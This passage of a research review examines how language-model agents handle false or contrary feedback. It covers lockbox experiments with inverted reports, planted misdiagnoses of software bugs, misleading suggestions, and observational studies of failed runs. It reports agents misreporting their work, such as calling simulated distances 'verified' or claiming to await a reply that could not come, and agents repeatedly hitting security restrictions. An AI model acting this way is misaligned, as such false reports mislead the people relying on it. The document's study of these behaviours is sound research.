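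Zenkri and Brock then tested the idea in a simulation without images, where GPT-4o read the joints' positions as text. The box behaved normally, but with a set probability the program inverted the reported outcome of the model's last action, so that a joint that had moved appeared not to have moved, or the reverse. They tried seven probabilities, from 0% to 60%, with 30 trials each.

With true reports, GPT-4o opened the box in seven of 30 trials (23.3%). The success rate rose with more frequent inversion, peaked at about 2.85 times that level (20 of 30) when the inversion probability was 40%, and fell at higher probabilities. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but if the trials were independent, the 95% intervals are about 12% to 41% with true reports and 49% to 81% at the peak. The gain is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, even though the peak is the best of six noisy conditions.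 The position of the peak is much less certain, because two neighbouring conditions with 30 trials each could easily differ by 20 points by chance.

A report that is wrong 40% of the time gives almost no information about whether the joint moved, at most about 0.03 bits, compared with up to one bit for a report that is always right. Unless later descriptions of the panel corrected the false reports, GPT-4o did best when it had very little information about the effects of its actions. Better reasoning about the mechanism is therefore unlikely to explain the gain.

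Zenkri and Brock used different models on the robot and in the simulation, and they regard the simulation as evidence for a plausible mechanism, not as an explanation of the robot results. Both models come from OpenAI and are no longer current, and both experiments used a single puzzle.

### Repeated sequences of actions

Zenkri and Brock write that the success rates don't explain how noise helps, and suggest that it may do so by interrupting loops. They define a loop as any sequence of three or more actions that appears at least twice in a trial. With true reports, about 80% of trials contained a loop. This share was lowest near 40% inversion, about 26% below its level with true reports, and rose again with more noise. Conditions with more loops tended to have lower success rates (correlation −0.69).

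In their interpretation, a failed attempt leaves the panel unchanged, so the model reads the same description again and has nothing new to prompt a different choice. This resembles the copying term in Gumaan's experiments, where the text of a failed call in the transcript made the model more likely to repeat the call.

The loop measure has two weaknesses. A trial ends when the box opens, so successful trials are shorter and have less room for a repeated sequence, while every failed trial has 20 actions. This alone would produce a negative correlation between loops and success. The measure also can't distinguish an agent that is stuck from one that is guessing. By a rough calculation, a program that picked one of the four joints at random 20 times would repeat some sequence of three in about 80% of trials. Comparing only the first few actions of every trial would remove the effect of length,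 and a random agent would provide the missing baseline.

### Three explanations of the lockbox result

One explanation is that the model largely ignores the reports and repeats itself, and that noise helps by changing the text it reads. If so, any variation in the transcript would have helped.

The model may also trust the reports too much. A joint that is stuck now may move after another joint shifts, but a model that takes "did not move" as final will not try it again. A false report that the joint has moved, or that another has not, could lead the model to try combinations it had wrongly ruled out.

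The effect may also be specific to this puzzle. With four joints, 20 actions and no penalty for a wrong choice, almost any variation in the agent's choices might help. If a simpler box opened once the agent had picked the right joint at each of four stages, and wrong choices did nothing, random choices would open it within 20 actions in about 77% of trials. The figure would be lower for a real lockbox, where a wrong move can undo progress, but GPT-4o's 23% success rate with true reports may still be worse than guessing. Zenkri and Brock compare o1 with a strategy modelled on human problem solving, which always opened the box, but not with random choice.

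These explanations make different predictions about further tests:

| Further test | Noise breaks loops | Model trusts reports too much | Puzzle rewards any variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep reports true and add random, irrelevant text | Success rises | Little change | Success rises if the text makes choices more varied |
| Replay the same history and invert only the last report | Next choice changes no more than with irrelevant text | Next choice changes to suit the report | No clear prediction |
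| Replace the model with random choices | Success is lower than with 40% inversion | Success is lower than with 40% inversion | Success is about the same |
| Add joints and make wrong moves costly | Gain remains if the model still loops | Gain remains if the model still rules out joints too early | Gain disappears |

The second test is the most useful for measuring feedback sensitivity because it measures how the model responds to a single report. The explanations could also each be partly true. For example, a model may loop because it relies on a report that nothing has changed.

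The decline above 40% is a small hint that GPT-4o uses what the reports say. If noise helped only by making the reports unpredictable, inverting 60% of them would help as much as inverting 40%, because the two are equally unpredictable. But at 60%, a model that believes the reports is wrong more often than one that guesses. With 30 trials in each condition, the evidence for the decline is too weak to settle whether GPT-4o uses the reports' content.

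### A successful action that seems to have done nothing

In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave false feedback to agents that had to message several colleagues in turn at a simulated software company. The experimenters found the steps at which an agent had switched from one colleague's chat to another, and replaced the page it saw next with the page from before the switch, so that the switch appeared to have had no effect. They then froze the transcript and asked each model for one next step.

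The page showed that the old chat was still open, so a careful model would try again. Many models instead wrote their next message as though the switch had worked, which in a real company could send one employee's password to another. Across this test and a similar one on websites, the share of such responses ranged from 20.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 56.4% for Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B, with GPT-4o at 38.5%.

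These models missed the false report rather than being deceived by it, and acted on what they expected the page to show. The page contained no error message, so the result fits ToolMaze's finding that agents handle undeclared failures badly. It also shows why an experimenter can't assume that a false report has changed what an agent believes.

### Planted explanations of a software bug

Another part of the benchmark misstates the reason for a failure. Zhang, Sun and colleagues took real software issues from SWE-bench Verified that at least three of five models had already solved, to rule out impossible tasks. They gave o4-mini, an OpenAI model, the bug report, comments from the discussion and the correct repair, and asked it to write two or three professional-sounding sentences that stayed close to the relevant code and blamed a plausible but wrong cause. They added this misdiagnosis to the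 end of the bug report.

A coding agent using GPT-4.1 then worked on each changed task. When o4-mini judged that the agent had gathered the relevant information and was ready to act, the experimenters cut the transcript off. Each tested model received the same transcript and produced its next thought and action, which o4-mini sorted into three types:

- **Adopts.** The model accepts the false cause and acts on it. In one case, the misdiagnosis blamed a web framework's handling of a certain kind of binary data. The agent had already seen code that handled this data correctly, but it repeated the false explanation and added a redundant fix.
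- **Partly influenced.** The model neither endorses nor questions the false cause, but its search follows it. One agent went to look at the function that the misdiagnosis had named.
- **Resists.** The model doubts the false cause, checks it or works on the right one. One agent read the code in question, saw that it could not produce the reported behaviour and looked elsewhere.

For each model, the paper reports an average score and the share of responses that adopt the false cause. Readers can use these to calculate the shares of partly influenced and resistant responses if a partly influenced response counts as half of a resistant one, as the reported scores imply.

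| Model | Adopts | Partly influenced | Resists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49% | 23% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 33% | 30% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 36% | 24% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 43% | 31% | 25% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 39% | 34% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 42% | 22% | 37% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24% | 33% | 42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20% | 38% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 49% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34% | 31% | 35% |
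| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 22% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 28% | 37% |

Except for DeepSeek-reasoner, every model adopted the false cause in at least a fifth of cases, and none resisted it in more than 42%. DeepSeek-reasoner adopted it in only 5%, but it completed only part of the test because some transcripts were too long for it.

A gap of ten points between models could be chance, since the percentages imply about 140 cases per model. Across three runs with some randomness in the models' choices, Qwen2.5-7B's adoption rate had a standard deviation of nine points. The judge, o4-mini, is another source of error. It agreed with human raters 76% of the time on a sample of 160 responses from all parts of the benchmark. Its instructions also told it to count an uncritical or empty thought as adoption, so the first column probably includes some responses in which the model did not comment.

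The experiment has no control in which the models continue from the same point without the misdiagnosis, and some of them would have chosen the wrong repair anyway. The models also inherited a transcript that GPT-4.1 wrote after reading the false explanation, and that transcript may already have led them toward the same explanation. Because the test ends after one step, it can't show whether a model that adopted the false cause would have dropped it when the repair failed.

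The misdiagnosis was also part of the user's request, not a report from the environment. Woo and colleagues found that the same error text can have very different effects in these two places, so these rates may not apply to false error messages.

### Wrong advice to newer models

In *XYEval*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar manipulation on full tasks with newer models, and compared each model's performance with its own on the original benchmark. A generator model saw the correct solution and wrote a confident suggestion that named the wrong cause, the wrong file or setting, or the wrong change, such as "I think the issue is in" followed by the wrong place. Unlike the models in the one-step test, these agents could run code and discover their mistake. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in two of the six benchmarks, one of software issues and one of command-line work.

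| Model | SWE-bench Verified, original | With wrong suggestion | Terminal-Bench, original | With wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.2 | 68.8 | 67.4 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.0 | 70.8 | 68.5 | 44.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.8 | 71.4 | 67.4 | 53.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.0 | 75.5 | 67.9 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.5 | 64.0 | 76.5 | 58.0 |

All five models solved fewer tasks with the wrong suggestions, but they still solved most of the software issues. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set, Gemini 3.7 Flash did slightly better with the wrong suggestions, at 63.0% against 61.5%. An instruction to watch for misleading suggestions helped only partly.

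The comparison between models is less reliable than the drop itself. On Terminal-Bench, each Gemini model received suggestions it wrote itself, while Claude and GPT-5.5 received suggestions from Gemini 3.5 Flash. On SWE-bench Verified, the false suggestion replaced any diagnosis or proposed fix in the original report, so part of the drop may come from losing useful advice. The suggestions also mix causes, locations and remedies, and the scores don't separate their effects.

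*From Finding to Fixing* (Shi, Yang and Chen, 2026) gives the best evidence on whether agents recover after starting in the wrong place. The researchers gave three models lists of suspicious code locations produced by six automatic tools. They did not plant any errors, but some lists were completely misleading. For those lists, they recorded whether the agent began with the listed locations and, if so, whether it later reached a file that the correct repair changes. The table adds up their counts for the six tools, so the same bug can appear more than once.

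| Model | Misleading lists | Agent started from the list | Of these, later reached the right file |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 507 | 432 (85%) | 372 (86%) |
| DeepSeek-v4 Flash | 543 | 390 (72%) | 363 (93%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 615 | 564 (92%) | 253 (45%) |

All three models usually followed the misleading list at first. GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-v4 Flash then usually found the right file, but Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did so less than half the time. Shi and colleagues also compared repairs of the same bugs with and without a list. When the list contained no correct location, the agents' repair rate was still lower in 16 of 18 comparisons, by up to 12.3 points.

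These agents were given a wrong location, as the agents in the type-error experiment sometimes were, not a wrong cause. Reaching the right file also doesn't show that an agent noticed a contradiction, because an agent that searches a large part of the program regardless of what it reads would reach it too.

Agents can also arrive at a wrong cause by themselves. In distributed systems, where a fault can spread across several machines, *DistDebug-Bench* (2026) found that small differences in the search terms or the first file opened could lead an agent to a different part of the code when the bug report was unclear. In one case the report emphasised a part of the system that wasn't faulty, and the agent settled on a coherent but wrong diagnosis. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues, 2026) found that every agent tested resolved significantly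 more issues when given a short explanation, inferred from passing and failing tests, of how the failing runs diverged. But a useful diagnosis usually names variables or conditions in the code, so an agent could benefit by looking there without modelling the cause.

### A permanent refusal reported as a timeout

No published experiment appears to have given an agent a false cause in the error message itself and then tracked what the agent did. This is the least tested way of changing feedback.

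Experiments usually inject a fault and report it truthfully. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) uses nine kinds of fault and returns the error that the real component would produce. After a timeout, a network error or a locked database, a retry succeeds with probability 0.5. After a permission error or any of the other five kinds of fault, every retry fails. The message always matches the tool's behaviour, so an agent that links certain words in the message with certain responses will look as competent as one that works out what is happening.

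An experimenter could separate the two by leaving a file locked and reporting a timeout. This case also matters to developers. The inference engine built by Woo and colleagues sorts errors by their wording, treating "permission denied" as unrecoverable and "Gateway Timeout" as transient. If a service reported a refusal as a gateway timeout, the engine would advise the model to retry.

An agent that believes a timeout message should retry at first, because the message is usually right. Suppose it starts with a 90% probability that the fault is temporary, and a 10% probability that the message is wrong and the fault is permanent. Suppose also that a temporary fault clears with probability 0.5 on each retry. After n failed retries, the probability that the fault is permanent is

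0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5^n)

This probability rises from 18% after one failed retry to 47% after three and 78% after five. An agent that updates this way would retry a few times and then check something else, such as the file's permissions. An agent that only follows the message would keep retrying until it ran out of steps.

An agent that always retries three times and then moves on would look much like the first agent, so the experimenter has to vary the evidence as well as the number of failures. After the first failed retry, one group of agents could receive a folder listing that shows the file is locked, and another group a listing of the same length that doesn't show this. An agent that revises its view should stop retrying sooner when it sees the lock, while one that counts its retries would make the same number in both groups.

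### When a false cause reveals a belief about the obstacle

An agent that acts on a false cause given in an error message has used the message's content, but it may have no idea what is blocking it, like the obedient agent in the port-number example.

An agent that has a belief about the obstacle should also expect certain results and revise the belief when they don't appear. The diagnosing agent does this when its permission check shows that the supposedly locked file doesn't exist. This pattern would be good evidence that an agent has a working hypothesis, particularly if its later actions also fit the new explanation. For instance, an agent that has concluded that a whole folder is locked should not try other files in it.

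The agent might still appear to revise a belief it never held, because it has learned to search whenever a file is missing, whatever it read earlier. To test this, the experimenter could show the same permission check to agents that had received the false cause and to agents that had read only "error". If the false cause shaped the agents' expectations, the two groups should differ in what they check first and in how much evidence they need before changing their approach. Unfamiliar obstacles would also help, since a model can't have learned a standard response to a fault the experimenter has just invented.

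None of the experiments above meets this standard. The lockbox experiment gives false reports throughout a trial, but its results cover success and loops, not how the model responded to an individual contradiction. *MIRAGE-Bench* stops at the first response. *XYEval* lets agents discover their mistake, but its scores show only how many tasks they finished. The data from Shi and colleagues come closest, because they show agents starting from a false lead and ending up in the right place.

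To recover, an agent also needs some way to find out that the reported cause is false. *DistDebug-Bench* notes that an agent often has no cheap test of whether a suspected piece of code is the true cause, and that agents sometimes give up on testing because they try to reproduce a whole incident instead of a small part of it. Under those conditions, agents may fail to revise their diagnosis because it is hard to check. An agent that recovers also hasn't necessarily revised its beliefs. The agents in *Don't Blindly Trust It* may have recovered from one misleading search result without rejecting it.

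### Testing the same distinction in animals

Animal psychologists face a similar problem, because a rat may press a lever to get a reward or simply from habit. One way to tell is to change how the outcome depends on the action. Hammond (1980), in *The Effect of Contingency upon the Appetitive Conditioning of Free-Operant Behavior*, trained thirsty rats to press a lever for water and then made water just as likely when they did not press. Rats acting purely from habit would have carried on as before. These rats could still get water after pressing, but they pressed less because pressing no longer made water more likely.

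Auersperg, Kacelnik and von Bayern (2013), in *Explorative Learning and Functional Inferences*, ran a related test with Goffin's cockatoos. After some birds had learned to open a box with five interlocking devices, the experimenters changed the order of the locks or made some of them ineffective. In most tests the birds adjusted instead of repeating the sequence they had learned.

The lockbox experiment with GPT-4o, by contrast, falsified only the reports, and the joints always worked in the same way. An animal in experiments like Hammond's sees the real effects of its actions. A language-model agent knows them only through text, so an experimenter can change the text, the real effect or both. The closest equivalent to Hammond's experiment would keep the error message the same and change whether a retry works. Retrying after "timeout" would work in one set of episodes and never work in another.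 An agent that tracks what its retries achieve should retry less in the second set as the failures accumulate.

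## What agents do with contrary evidence in unmanipulated runs

Experimenters who falsify feedback usually choose the failure and study a short task. Other researchers read transcripts of ordinary runs, in which nobody changed what the agent saw. These agents make their own mistakes and often work on longer tasks. They may meet the evidence against a mistake many steps before or after making it, mixed in with everything else they have read. But an ordinary run has no control run with different feedback, so when an agent changes course after an error message, a reader of the transcript can't tell whether it would have done so anyway. Nor can the reader tell whether an agent that carries on overlooked the message or judged it unimportant.

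### Evidence present but unused

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs of six systems in which several language-model agents work together. Magentic-One, where an orchestrator agent plans the work and assigns it to others that browse the web, read files or write code, produced 29 of the runs. CaptainAgent, where a manager assembles a team of agents with expert roles, produced 59, and the last seven came from a mixed collection. The tasks were mostly research questions, with some programming. The results are broken down only by system, so they can't be attributed to any particular model. The collections of runs were published in 2025, so the models are probably older than those in most of the controlled experiments.

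Wang and colleagues gave each transcript to a separate instance of Claude, Anthropic's model, with written instructions for filling in 38 fields. Claude looked for the earliest mistake that contributed to the final failure. It also recorded whether the transcript contained evidence against that mistake before the failure, and how the agents responded to it. Such evidence appeared in 68 of the 95 runs (72%).

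| What the agents did with the evidence | Runs |
|---|---|
| Acted on it | 7 |
| Acknowledged it and carried on unchanged | 19 |
| Had it in their input and never mentioned it | 41 |

The counts add up to 67. The instructions also allowed for evidence that no agent had seen, which may account for the remaining run.

In one of the 19 runs with acknowledged evidence, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Wang and colleagues' example of unmentioned evidence comes from outside the sample. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was, but it sent the question to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for a reply, even though two of its observations contained evidence of the mistake.

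In 32 of the 68 runs, the contrary evidence was already in the transcript when the agent made the mistake. In the controlled experiments, by contrast, an error message arrives immediately after the action it concerns. An agent that overlooks something it read long ago may still respond well to an error message it has just received.

Contrary evidence appeared in 90% of Magentic-One's runs and 64% of CaptainAgent's. Magentic-One's runs were much longer, with a median of about 33 steps against 9, so there were more chances for something in the transcript to contradict the mistake.

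No human checked the labels behind the central count. Wang and colleagues did compare the step where Claude located the mistake with the step human annotators had earlier marked as decisive, and the two were within one step of each other in 52 of 88 runs. This comparison tests where the mistake occurred, but not whether the agents ignored the evidence against it. Claude rated its confidence as medium in more than half of the records.

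A model that reads a failed run may also find fault too easily. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) asked several models to find the mistake in a run and mixed in ten successful runs as decoys. Judges that used GPT-6 reported a mistake in eight of the ten. Some of these reports may be right, since successful runs can contain real mistakes, but the result suggests caution about labels from a single model that knows the run failed.

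Some runs also ended before the agents could use the evidence. In 55% of the Magentic-One runs in the sample, the model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator, and the harness then returned a final answer that no agent had written. Evidence that arrived shortly before the interruption would count as unused, although the agents might have acted on it in the next step.

### A new plan with the old belief

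In 29 of the 95 runs, an agent, a tool or a verifier flagged a problem. Agents responded to problems in 34 runs, usually by making a new plan or trying again. According to Wang and colleagues, none of these responses fully removed the wrong belief or data that had caused the problem, and four removed part of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief behind the loop, so the loop returned in another form.

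Suppose an agent wrongly believes that a certain web page lists a museum's opening hours. It reads the page and doesn't find them. The orchestrator notices the lack of progress and plans to scroll further down. When this fails, it plans to search the page for the word "hours", and then to reload it. The agent never repeats an action exactly, so its repeat rate, the measure used in the controlled studies of repetition, would be zero. But every action assumes that the page lists the hours, even though each failure adds evidence that it doesn't.

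The finding that no response succeeded follows largely from how Wang and colleagues chose what to record. From each failed run, they recorded a mistake that contributed to the failure, so any mistake that a response had fully corrected would not be in the data. Their comparison with the human labels shows that agents in these runs did correct some mistakes. In 11 runs, Claude located the mistake later than the human annotators had. In most of these, the earlier mistake was real, but the agents had repaired it and then failed because of another.

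*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) reports the same pattern in an audit of 100 failed episodes from twelve models. The agents had to meet requirements that their instructions didn't fully state. In 21% of the episodes, a check the agent ran itself printed the violation, but the agent made no edit in response across all four of its submissions. In another 11%, the agent fixed the reported instance but still didn't meet the rule behind it. These partial fixes resemble a new plan that keeps the old belief, because the agent used the feedback to choose an edit without working out what it implied about the requirement.

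Other runs on the same benchmark show that models can use such feedback. On one task, GPT-5.6 Luna began with a score of 0.2, acted on each of three observations in the round it received them, and finished with a full score of 1.0. It also met a fourth requirement that was not in any of the messages.

### What a sample of failed runs leaves out

A sample of only failed runs makes agents look less responsive to contrary evidence than they are. Suppose 100 runs contain evidence against a mistake, and agents act on it in 60 of them. If 90% of those 60 runs succeed and 10% of the other 40 do, then 6 of the 60 fail and 36 of the 40 fail. A researcher who collected only the 42 failures would find that agents had acted on the evidence in 6 of them, or 14%, when the true figure was 60%. Wang and colleagues' figure of 7 in 68 is therefore compatible with agents that use contrary evidence most of the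 time.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, examined 1,794 runs of coding agents on command-line tasks, of which 610 succeeded. The agents used seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people independently checked each failed run, with high agreement. Some agents made a serious error, recovered and completed the task, while others got stuck in long repair attempts that failed. Recovery may explain some of the successes, but errors on easier tasks may also be easier to repair.

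In many of the failed runs, the agent got little useful evidence in time, so those failures don't show that it neglected a warning. By step 7, half of the failed runs contained the error that decided the outcome. By about step 12, half had passed the last point from which the agent might have recovered, and by about step 16, half had shown a visible sign of trouble. These medians don't describe any single run, and "the last point" means only that Zhao and colleagues saw no recovery after it.

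A failed run may also have failed even if the agent had used the evidence better. In *Executable Prefix Values*, a coding agent attempted 150 tasks eight times each. It solved 77 tasks every time and 28 never, and by a rough calculation those 28 account for more than half of its failures. The agent may have ignored evidence on these tasks too, but perhaps it could not have solved them anyway.

Successful runs also often contain errors. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which compares harnesses on realistic tasks, found an error in 403 of 1,400 runs that earned full marks. In its general sample, agents recovered after 89.8% of labelled tool errors. A failed tool call is usually reported as a failure, whereas the contrary evidence in the study of multi-agent systems could be any observation that conflicted with a belief. This partly explains the large difference between the two studies, since agents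 in ToolMaze also handled declared and undeclared failures very differently.

Agents also neglected evidence in runs that were not selected for failure. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times on simulated scientific tasks. In 68% of transcripts, the agent gathered a result and did not use it. In only 26% did the agent revise a belief at least once because a result had refuted it.

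These figures don't measure only neglect of contrary evidence, because some unused results may have agreed with the agent's belief or had no bearing on it. The share of transcripts with unused results ranged from 60% in tasks that required the agent to test hypotheses to 82% in tasks with a fixed procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. Agents reliably solved the guided versions of the fixed-procedure tasks, so ignoring a result in those tasks evidently often did no harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under test, assigned the labels.

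### Recovery without a stated diagnosis

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, counted how often agents recover without outside help. They collected 1,259 transcripts of agents that used websites and desktop programs, and identified 1,403 errors. For each error they recorded up to three points:

- **Onset** is the step at which the error first appears.
- **Recognition** is the first step at which the agent acknowledges the error or takes an action clearly aimed at correcting it.
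- **Recovery** is the first step at which the observed state shows that the error no longer stands in the way, according to a criterion written for that error.

For example, an agent searching for a flight selected the browser's address bar at step 3 instead of the departure field. It typed "SEA" there at step 4, recognised the problem at step 5 and reopened the airline's site at step 8 to resume the search. Recovery means only that the agent corrected the local error, so the agent may still fail the task.

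Agents recovered from 725 of the 1,403 errors. The median recovery took two steps on desktop and browser tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, and three steps on a separate set of web tasks.

| Model | Tasks | Errors recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | OSWorld | 45.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | OSWorld | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | OSWorld | 60.9% |
| GPT-5 | Web | 32.8% |

The web figure is not directly comparable with the others because the tasks and harness were different. The web transcripts also had no screenshots, so the annotators may have missed recoveries that the text did not show. Two language models proposed the labels and three researchers checked every one, but seeing the proposals may have influenced the researchers.

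In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the annotators found no point at which the agent recognised the error. Duan and colleagues describe an agent that had already learned that one product was over budget and another met all the requirements, but kept switching between the two pages. The loop ended when it eventually chose the right product, but it never remarked on the switching or took a step aimed at stopping it.

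Probably more than 172 recoveries had no stated diagnosis, because an agent could also meet the definition of recognition by its actions alone. However, an agent may notice a problem without writing about it.

An agent can also recognise an error without understanding it. The agent that typed into the address bar had to notice that the page was wrong, but reopening the site would have been a sensible response to almost any problem with that page. The rote agent in the port-number example could recover too if its fixed sequence included reopening the page.

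Agents also often recovered from a mistake and then made the same kind again, which is a further reason for doubt. Duan and colleagues paired each recovered error with every later error in the same run, and in 200 of the 613 pairs the two errors were of the same type. Agents recovered from the later error in 76.0% of these pairs, compared with 47.5% when the types differed. Duan and colleagues suggest that the earlier recovery helped. But a type of error that an agent has recovered from once is probably one it already found easy to fix, and the study has no comparison with agents that met the second error without having recovered from the first.

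Overall, agents were no more successful when they recovered from only some of their errors than when they recovered from none. They completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from only some and 20.6% when they recovered from none. In unsuccessful runs, they recovered from 37.8% of their errors on average. A study that records only the mistake behind each failure would miss these recoveries.

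### Persistence after a denial

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, tested twelve models, from MiniMax M3 to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 89 command-line tasks under security restrictions like those that companies impose. Under the strictest policy, agents could reach only approved internet addresses, could write only to certain folders and had no administrator rights. Nobody told the agents about the restrictions, so they encountered each one as an ordinary system error. The table covers the 2,051 trials under this policy that had complete logs.

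| Restriction | Trials with a denial | Total denials | Average per trial with a denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 500 | 5,250 | 10.5 |
| Administrator rights | 283 | 392 | 1.4 |
| Protected folders | 158 | 158 | 1.0 |

Davidovich and colleagues counted denied operations, not agents' decisions, so their counts aren't enough to conclude that agents accept a lack of administrator rights but keep trying to get past a network block. A single command can send many network requests, and programs that install software commonly retry failed requests automatically. The researchers say they can't distinguish these automatic retries from deliberate ones in their data.

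Differences in data collection may also widen the gap. The program that enforced the network restriction logged the requests it refused, including any whose errors never appeared in the agent's transcript. For protected folders, the researchers had to infer denials from error messages in the transcript, and they counted repeated output from one operation only once.

They estimate that 62% of the network denials were repeated attempts to reach an address that had already refused the agent in the same trial. That leaves about four denials per trial for addresses the agent had not yet tried, still almost three times the average number of denials over administrator rights. These first attempts may be reasonable, because one refusal is weak evidence that the next address will also refuse, whereas a lack of administrator rights affects every command that needs them.

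The wording of the errors may matter too. A refused connection can look temporary, and the network block often returned only the code HTTP 403, with no reason. The other restrictions produced errors that look final, such as "read-only file system", and Davidovich and colleagues found no repeated attempts after them. They consider this consistent with agents using the error to judge whether a retry could work. But the programs that return network errors also retry automatically, so the effects of the wording and the automatic retries can't be separated in these data. Counting the agent's commands instead of its requests would help separate them.

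Few trials were near the average of 10.5. One trial had 171 network denials, and five tasks accounted for more than half of all denials. Davidovich and colleagues excluded the incomplete logs from over a third of the trials under this policy, so the totals are lower bounds.

Agents that met a denial usually had good reason to keep working, because 82 of the 89 tasks could still be completed within the restrictions. The other seven were impossible under the policy, so the correct response was to stop and report the problem, as it was in the controlled tests with unrecoverable errors. Agents met an average of 10.2 denials per trial on these seven tasks, but this average doesn't show how many denials came after the agent had enough evidence to stop.

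### Natural runs beside controlled tests

The controlled measurements of repetition come mostly from models with fewer than 70 billion parameters, while several of the observational studies include the strongest commercial models of their time. The controlled results could therefore be too pessimistic for current agents. On OSWorld tasks where all three tested models made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 64.4% of them, against 43.8% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This is evidence that recovery improves between generations of one model family, but it doesn't show whether the newer model reads error messages better or has better habits.

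Researchers also know less about what the model read in a natural run than in a controlled test, where they write the exact text. The log of a natural run may contain a result that never reached the model. *Harness-Bench* found that in 38 of 237 inspected runs of one model and harness, the model should have been seeing tool results for the first time but instead received a notice that the harness had shortened the transcript. Someone reading only the complete tool outputs might conclude that the agent had ignored this evidence.

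Ríos-García and colleagues came closer to an experiment by adding steps from earlier runs to an agent's history before the agent started. On tasks with a fixed procedure, one or two steps from a successful run were enough to raise the success rate, while steps from a failed run left it about the same. The steps from failed runs included both the actions and their results, so the test can't show whether the agents used the feedback.

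A sharper test would restore a natural run to the point where contrary evidence first appears, then compare how the agent continues with the real evidence and with placebo text. This would measure feedback sensitivity on a mistake the agent made itself. Restoring a run is often feasible, since the replay method in *Executable Prefix Values* reconstructed 70 of 94 recorded runs.
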